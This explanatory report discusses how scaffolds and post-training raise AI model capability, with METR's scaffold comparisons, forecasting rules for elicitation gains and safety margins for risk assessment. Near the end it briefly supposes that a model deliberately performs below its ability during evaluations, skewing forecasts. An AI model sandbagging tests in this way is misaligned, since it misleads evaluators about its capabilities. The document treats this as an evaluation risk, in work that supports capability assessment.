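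METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has trained it well for agent work. It still expected substantial room for improvement. It could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's restricted service, and it left many obvious techniques untried. The tasks may also have resembled work that OpenAI had already trained the model to do, so elicitation might produce larger gains on dangerous tasks. But METR had chosen some tasks partly because a similar agent could solve them, which may have exaggerated the differences between agents.

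A more elaborate scaffold could also lower scores. METR tested two popular open-source agents with the same model, and both did noticeably worse than METR's basic agent.

### Claude Code and Codex in METR's tests

In February 2026, METR tested whether commercial scaffolds would raise its time horizon estimates, which are usually for a 50% success rate rather than the 80% that AISI used. It compared Claude Code with ReAct for Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's Codex with Triframe for GPT-5. ReAct runs a single loop, while Triframe uses extra copies of the model to give advice, propose actions and rate them before each step.

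METR estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a random sample from the results and recalculates the time horizon. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so the test gave no sign of a difference. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which suggests that Codex may have been worse, though the difference was not statistically significant.

METR compared each commercial scaffold with whichever of its own two scaffolds, ReAct or Triframe, seemed to work better for the same model. Preliminary results suggested that this was ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5. This was a harder test for the commercial scaffolds than comparing both with the same simple loop.

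A token budget that was too small could have hidden an advantage. Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens per attempt and GPT-5 had 16 million. Opus 4.5's results in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off at 8 million, so METR raised its limit to 32 million. The preliminary time horizon barely changed.

The test had other weaknesses. METR used the general GPT-5 model instead of GPT-5-Codex, which OpenAI had adapted for coding. The researcher who ran the test doubted that the adapted model would more than double the time horizon, but a somewhat smaller gain would still matter. METR's connections to the two products were also rough, and a few changes, such as telling agents not to give up early, might have raised the agents' scores moderately.

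Programmers mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, whereas METR's agents worked alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help, although no user was present. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes completed every item in a plan even when the plan had led to a poor solution. Commercial scaffolds may therefore help more when a person is there to correct the agent.

METR had seen no major improvement in earlier tests of Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, or of Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. These tests cover several generations of models and show no sign that the advantage of commercial scaffolds is growing. However, METR describes the earliest tests as initial experiments, and there could still be a modest trend even though none of the tests showed a clear difference.

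### Training a model inside its developer's scaffold

A developer can adapt its model and scaffold to each other. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could train Claude inside Claude Code with reinforcement learning while adjusting Claude Code to Claude's strengths. Outside companies could not easily copy this because they cannot train the model. The gain from Claude Code might then grow with each new Claude model, while the gain from outside scaffolds shrinks. Some outside scaffolds might even produce lower scores with a newer model.

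HAL's results page, *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*, gives the model scores on CORE-Bench Hard of 42.2% with CORE-Agent and 33.3% with the general scaffold, or 19 and 15 of the 45 tasks. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the week after HAL published its results, the researcher Nicholas Carlini contacted the team with far better ones from a scaffold that used Claude Code. The team checked his work for three days and declared the benchmark solved.

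Some of the increase came from corrections to the grading, according to HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard* page. Unless the team corrected the CORE-Agent runs in the same way, the difference between the scaffolds is exaggerated. CORE-Agent may also have been a poor fit for Opus 4.5. The same model gained nothing from Claude Code in METR's test, where the baseline was a simple loop that worked well. Running METR's ReAct scaffold on CORE-Bench Hard would show how much of the improvement was specific to Claude Code.

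Results from the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 suggest that a model does not necessarily score highest in the scaffold built by the company that trained it. According to the blog post *Harness Performance on Terminal-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in Anthropic's own scaffold, Claude Code, compared with 74.7% in Terminus-KIRA and 81.8% in ForgeCode. The post takes these figures from a leaderboard, and the entries may differ in budget or in how closely their developers tailored them to the benchmark.

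Training can also have the opposite effect and make scaffolds more interchangeable. The Qwen Team trained Qwen3-Coder-Next on records from six scaffolds, and the model scored almost the same in three of them on SWE-bench Verified. Whether a developer's scaffold gains or loses value may therefore depend on how many scaffolds the developer includes in training.

A developer's scaffold may increase its lead over other scaffolds without helping the model more. For example, a model trained only in Claude Code might get worse at using a plain command line, which would also widen the gap. To separate these effects, researchers would need to run two successive models in the developer's scaffold, an outside scaffold and a simple loop, then check whether the newer model improved in all three or became dependent on one.

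The answer also affects security. If a model and scaffold work well only together, someone who steals just one gets much less than the full capability. But a thief could use a good scaffold to strengthen many models at once if it helps every model. Gundlach and colleagues note that the software behind Claude Code has already leaked by accident.

### Is there a large reserve left to elicit?

AI safety researchers disagree about how much capability remains hidden in current models. Those who think a lot remains point out that when OpenAI released GPT-3, its users did not know most of what they would later get it to do. Companies now move quickly from one model to the next, and few people return to study an old one. On this view, anyone who claims that little remains must believe that today's evaluators are almost as good at elicitation as all the engineers who will work on it over the next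 several years. Failing to think of a better technique now is weak evidence that nobody will find one.

Reasoning models support this argument. Developers greatly improved performance by training models to reason at length, which suggests that ordinary prompting had left much of earlier models' ability unused. In a smaller example, a team that specialises in evaluating agents published a CORE-Bench score that an outsider far exceeded within about a week, using the same model.

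Sceptics reply that developers have since used reinforcement learning to draw out much of the capability that was easy to elicit. They add that models often fail because they reason badly about hard problems, which a new scaffold does little to fix. A very detailed prompt may raise the score, but some of the improvement comes from the person who worked out how to solve the task. METR's results fit this view, since its considerable elicitation effort added much less than OpenAI's post-training, and polished commercial scaffolds later added no measurable gain.

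Some of the disagreement is about who could draw out a model's untapped ability. METR's GPT-4 experiment is evidence that outsiders can add little with scaffolding, but it is weaker evidence about what a developer, or a thief with the model's weights, could achieve with more training. The kind of task also matters, because developers have put great effort into coding, where software can check the result, but less into tasks such as running a small business or using a computer through its screen. Sceptics accept that models may have untapped ability on those tasks. They suggest estimating it by assuming that the model could perform as well on them as it does on the tasks its developer has trained it for, although nobody knows exactly how to match the two kinds of task.

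A large reserve of untapped ability today would not show that the reserve is growing, and arguments about whether it will grow do not establish a trend either. It may grow because people become worse at eliciting models as the models become more advanced. Evaluators may not think of the right way to use an ability they do not understand, and a model might deliberately perform below its best. Sceptics can answer that better training may draw out abilities without anyone having to find the right prompt.

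Retesting old models would provide better evidence. Researchers could take the best models from one and two years ago, apply today's techniques with a generous budget, and compare the results with the best scores people achieved when each model was new. The difference would show how much evaluators missed at the time. If it were larger for the newer model, even though people have had less time to discover new techniques for it, that would be good evidence that the gains from elicitation are growing.

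## Forecasting the next model under each pattern

Until someone runs such retests, forecasters have to extrapolate from published scores. To predict a future model's score with good elicitation, they need a forecast of its plain score (its score without the elicitation technique) and a rule for how the gain from elicitation will change.

### How much the rule matters

Suppose today's model solves 20% of a set of tasks without a scaffold and 30% with one, and forecasters expect the next model to solve 60% without one. The scaffold adds 10 percentage points today, or 0.54 in log-odds. The table gives the next model's score with the scaffold under six rules, and shows how that score changes if the model's score without the scaffold is 10 points lower or higher than expected.

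| Rule for the gain | Plain score 50% | Plain score 60% | Plain score 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of points | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Same log-odds gain | 63% | 72% | 80% |
| Half the log-odds gain | 57% | 66% | 75% |
| Double the log-odds gain | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| Same share of failures removed | 56% | 65% | 74% |
| Same ratio of success rates | 75% | 90% | 105% |

The ratio rule doesn't work for a model this strong, because it forecasts an impossible score of 105%. The constant-points and constant log-odds rules give nearly the same forecast, so the choice between them matters little here. If the plain score is 60%, doubling the log-odds gain instead of halving it raises the forecast by 15 points. Under the constant log-odds rule, raising the plain score from 50% to 70% raises the forecast by 17 points. Uncertainty about the plain score therefore matters about as much as uncertainty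 about the rule, and together they give a range from 57% to 87%.

### Separate forecasts for plain and well-elicited agents

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, avoided choosing a rule by forecasting the two scores separately. They used a model's release date to predict its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' replies and pick the better one. They then used the rating to predict the benchmark score:

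rating = c × release date + d

score = σ(e × rating + f).

Here c, d, e and f are constants fitted to existing models, and σ turns log-odds into a success rate. For the low-elicitation forecast, the researchers ran 17 models in a simple scaffold with a command line, Python and a file editor, and stopped each run after 50 messages. For the high-elicitation forecast, they added the best scores from public leaderboards. These are their forecasts for January 2026.

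| Benchmark | Low elicitation | High elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, issue repair | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench, computer security | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench, AI research engineering (human expert = 1) | 0.73 | – |

The two SWE-bench forecasts imply that the gain from elicitation grows. When the researchers made them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in their scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one, a gap of 29 points, or 1.2 in log-odds. The forecasts are 33 points apart, or 1.7 in log-odds. This growth is a by-product of fitting two separate curves, and some of it may be spurious because the high-elicitation curve mixes scores from the simple scaffold with scores from many others.

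Pimpale and colleagues checked their method on 38 older models by fitting it to earlier releases and predicting later ones. For leading models, the typical error was 9.5 percentage points. They used tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, without agents, and some of the forecasts were for only two months ahead. The check therefore gives some support to the forecasts of plain scores but none to forecasts of the gap between low and high elicitation.

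Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored about 77% on SWE-bench Verified in both mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands, according to figures that Guo and colleagues collected. The low-elicitation forecast was therefore about 23 points too low. The high-elicitation forecast was about 10 points too high, unless another scaffold did much better. A reader who took the gap between the forecasts as the gain from a good scaffold would have expected 33 points, but the scores in OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent differed by less than one point.

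Later results show the same pattern. The low-elicitation forecast didn't reach 90% until January 2028, but Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.0% in mini-SWE-agent by September 2026. That score is consistent with the high-elicitation forecast, which reached 90% around March 2026, with a range from October 2025 to September 2027. Differences in scaffold and budget may explain some of the low forecast's error, since the researchers didn't use mini-SWE-agent. They had also warned that most of their data predated reasoning models. Training in reasoning and agent work probably let later models achieve much of the expected scaffold gain without a better scaffold.

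### Predicting a technique's gain from weaker models

It is also possible to forecast the gain from a single technique. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, condensed the benchmark scores of 77 pretrained models into a few measures of capability. They then fitted one curve for GSM8K scores without chain of thought and another for scores with it. Their simplest formulas express a model's capability as C, the training compute that a Llama 2 model would need to match it, in units of 10^21 operations:

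log-odds without chain of thought = 1.09 log₁₀(C) − 4.77

log-odds with chain of thought = 2.04 log₁₀(C) − 5.53.

Subtracting the first from the second gives the gain:

gain in log-odds = 0.95 log₁₀(C) − 0.76.

The gain is negative when C is below about 6, and it rises by 0.95 with each tenfold increase in C. The table lists the scores these formulas give, starting from the compute of the smallest Llama 2 model.

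| C | Without chain of thought | With chain of thought | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 6% | 17% | 10 | 1.1 |
| 840 | 17% | 61% | 44 | 2.0 |
| 8,400 | 38% | 92% | 54 | 3.0 |
| 84,000 | 65% | 99% | 34 | 3.9 |

The forecast gain in points rises and then falls, even though the log-odds gain keeps growing. How fast the log-odds gain grows depends on the task and the technique. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, each tenfold increase in C adds only 0.36 to the log-odds gain from chain of thought. On GSM8K, a majority vote over five chains of thought adds little beyond a single chain, and that extra gain grows by only 0.15 per tenfold increase in C.

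Ruan and colleagues tested the method by fitting it to the 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 and predicting the scores of the other 30. The predictions were fairly accurate. The researchers also published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The forecasts held up reasonably well, but those for the plain prompt were somewhat off, which is a drawback when the goal is to predict the difference between the two curves.

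The plain prompt gave pretrained models solved examples that showed no working, which encouraged them to answer directly. The formula therefore predicts how much written reasoning helps rather than how much a user gains by asking for it. A forecaster who used it to predict the gain from adding "Let's think step by step" would have greatly overestimated the gain for released models that already reason without being asked.

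Training data also affects the forecast. The Phi models, whose developers used synthetic training data, began to benefit from chain of thought at lower compute than other model families, but their gain then grew more slowly.

### Predicting the best post-trained score

A third approach leaves the plain score out altogether. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, asked how well a model can do after post-training, given the compute its developer spent on pretraining. For each benchmark, they fitted an S-shaped curve that about 98% of post-trained open models fall below:

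upper edge = y₀ + L × σ(a + βz).

Here z is the logarithm of pretraining compute, y₀ is the curve's floor, L is the curve's height above that floor, and a and β set the curve's position and steepness. At 10^24 operations, the curve gives 83% on an instruction-following test, 56% on MMLU-Pro (a broad knowledge test), and 54% on hard maths problems.

The researchers fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it on the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. A curve that is far too high would also pass this check, because 100% of models would fall below it. On a stricter measure that also penalises curves for being too high, the S-curve's error on new models was about 21% lower than that of a single number that ignored compute. The tests covered only the range of compute in the earlier data,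 so they provide little evidence about a model trained with more compute than any before it.

Maths was the main exception, because newer models kept scoring above the old curve. Zhang and colleagues later evaluated about 2,400 more models, released up to March 2026, and found that the maths curve had risen mostly at high compute. We would expect this if better post-training helped stronger models more, but the method cannot separate the effect of better post-training from that of better pretraining data.

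In the same study, pretrained models already scored close to the upper edge for post-trained models on MMLU-Pro, but far below it on maths and instruction following. Using the post-training gain on one benchmark to forecast the gain on another would therefore produce large errors. The benchmarks did not involve agents, so the results don't show how much a scaffold would add.

### A test on three Claude models

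SWE-bench Verified allows a small test of the simple rules. As the section on coding agents reports, the Tools scaffold scored 10.40 points higher than mini-SWE-agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 7.47 points higher with Claude 4 Sonnet. Suppose a forecaster knows both differences, knows that Claude 4 Opus scored 67.6% in mini-SWE-agent, and wants to predict its score in Tools.

| Rule | Prediction for Claude 4 Opus |
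|---|---|
| Same number of points as Claude 4 Sonnet | 75.1% |
| Same log-odds gain as Claude 4 Sonnet | 74.7% |
| Gain keeps falling as the plain score rises, in points or log-odds | 74.4% |
| Observed score | 73.2% |

All the predictions are slightly too high. Using only the older gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have given worse predictions, 78.0% in points or 76.2% in log-odds. But the predictions in the table differ by less than one percentage point, or about four tasks out of 500, so the test can't show which rule is best.

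Another version of the falling-gain rule treats the three models as evenly spaced and lowers the log-odds gain by the same amount at each step. Its prediction, 73.2%, matches the actual score exactly. But the two Claude 4 models belong to the same generation and have similar plain scores, so there is little reason to expect the gain to fall as much between them as between the two Sonnets. Three leaderboard entries are enough to illustrate the method but not to validate a rule.

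The test is also easier than a real forecast because it uses Opus's actual plain score, which a forecaster would also have had to predict before training. If that prediction were off by 10 points in either direction, about the typical error in Pimpale and colleagues' check, the constant log-odds prediction could be as low as 66% or as high as 83%.

### SaferAI's estimate of future gains

SaferAI, which works on AI risk assessment, wanted its assessments of openly released or stolen models to account for techniques not yet invented. For this work, Lifland, Becker and Campos made a rough estimate in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, based on research published up to October 2023. They built on Epoch AI's survey, in which most techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would.

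Lifland and colleagues first estimated a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) for each of five groups of techniques: tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several solutions, and further training on new data. They could not simply multiply these together, because the techniques overlap. Instead, they ordered the groups from the largest CEG, C₀, to the smallest, C₄, and discounted each one more than the last:

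total CEG = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴).

M is a number between 0 and 1 that represents how well the groups combine. They chose 0.6, partly by intuition, and the table shows how much the results depend on this choice. The totals come from applying their formula to their five group estimates for October 2023. The growth rates are also theirs.

| M | Total CEG in October 2023 | Growth per year |
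|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 1,200 | 4-fold |
| 0.6 | about 45,000 | 10-fold |
| 0.8 | about 2.4 million | 40-fold |

Lifland and colleagues asked readers not to take the tenfold figure too seriously because the work was incomplete and full of guesswork. They recommended that future forecasts use raw performance instead of CEG. They did not hold the computation spent on each task constant, so part of the growth may come from larger inference budgets.

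Their trend also doesn't show whether a stronger model would gain more, because it only estimates how fast people find ways to improve an existing one. They expected diminishing returns for any one model, and thought it practically impossible to bring GPT-2 up to GPT-4's level in competitive programming. Published research can hide these diminishing returns because researchers move on to techniques that suit newer, larger models. Their estimate therefore supports allowing for improvements after release, but not increasing that allowance with each new model.

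### What a fixed rule leaves out

A forecast that reuses the gain from earlier models assumes that the next model will get the same kinds of help. A new technique can break that assumption, as training models to reason did. Zhang and colleagues' method can detect such a change, because more than the expected 2% of new models would then be above the curve, but only after developers have trained those models.

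Rules also fail on tasks that current models can't do. If a model scores 0% with and without a scaffold, the result doesn't show whether the next model will use the scaffold well. Ruan and colleagues could often predict when an ability would appear, but they needed many models, including some that scored slightly above chance. An evaluator with only one or two models can test easier versions of the task, or score each step separately, to see how close the model is to succeeding.

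A model may also perform below its ability during tests. Suppose the next model can solve 60% of the tasks without the scaffold but solves only 40% when evaluators test it. The constant log-odds rule would then predict 53% with the scaffold instead of 72%. If the evaluators later used fine-tuning to restore the lost performance, they might report an unusually large elicitation gain and conclude that gains were growing, even though fine-tuning had only corrected a misleading baseline.

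### Safety margins

A safety margin is an allowance for capability that the evaluators' tests missed or that people will elicit later. Good elicitation before the test reduces the margin needed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the organisation's current procedure. METR staff first try a model on a small development set, where they choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger, separate set. Finally, they check whether it had enough tokens and whether it cheated. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

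The procedure measures present capability and adds no allowance for future techniques, so anyone who uses the result to decide on safeguards has to add one. For the strongest models, the measurement itself may be poor, since METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. Adding a fixed percentage to such a figure would make it look more precise than it is.

In the worked example, the central forecast is 72%, but the score would be 87% if the plain score were 10 points higher than expected and the log-odds gain doubled. A developer who wanted to cover that outcome would need a margin of 15 points, even though the scaffold adds only 10 points today.

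The developer might also want the margin to last for six months after release. Lifland and colleagues' growth rates imply that new techniques would help as much as a two- to sixfold increase in training compute in that time. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 1 to the log-odds, a model at 72% would reach 78% to 85%. Both the rates and the conversion are uncertain, which is a reason to retest regularly rather than rely on one large margin.

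### The cost of each mistake

Assuming that elicitation gains will grow is most justified for hard tasks that current models have only begun to do. Larger token budgets have recently helped newer models more on such tasks, and OpenCode's lead grew with model strength on large programming projects. If a forecaster doubles the log-odds gain in the worked example but the true gain is half of today's, the forecast will be 82% and the actual result 66%. The developer may then delay a useful model or pay for unnecessary safeguards. Repeated false alarms could make people less willing to act on a later warning.

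Forecasters who expect the gain to shrink can point to SWE-bench Verified, where the plain score rose much faster than expected and the large gap between low and high elicitation did not appear. They can also cite absorption and the fact that high plain scores leave limited room for gains. But if a forecaster expects the gain to halve and it doubles instead, the forecast is 66% and the result is 82%. A developer relying on that forecast who planned to introduce stronger security at 75% would not have it ready.

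For a risk assessor, one of the two mistakes may be much worse than the other. Suppose the extra security means a loss of 1 unit whether or not it turns out to be needed, and crossing the threshold without it means a loss of 10. Preparing is then worthwhile if the chance of crossing is above 10%, so the assessor can reasonably prepare for the gains to grow even while thinking they are more likely to shrink.

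A company deciding whether to keep its scaffold faces different risks. If it wrongly assumes that the gains will grow, it pays engineers to maintain software that adds little. If it wrongly assumes that they will shrink, it may discard a scaffold that still helps on large projects or saves tokens. It can often correct either mistake cheaply by running the new model with and without the scaffold soon after release, so it can allow a smaller margin for error.

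Choosing the rule by task and technique can avoid errors that don't show up in an average. Suppose half of the next model's tasks are issue repairs, which it solves 80% of the time without the scaffold, and half are large projects, which it solves 40% of the time. With the scaffold, the constant log-odds rule predicts 87% on repairs and 53% on projects. If the gain instead shrinks to 2 points on repairs and grows to 20 on projects, the actual scores are 82% and 60%. Their average is about 71%, close to the forecast of 70%, but the rule underestimates performance on projects by 7 points. That error matters if the dangerous tasks resemble projects more than repairs.

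This approach needs data on each kind of task, and small samples make the separate trends noisy. A forecaster can also bias the result by sorting a task into whichever category gives the preferred answer. Forecasters could limit this bias by recording the categories and rules before the new model's scores are available, as Ruan and colleagues did with their formulas.
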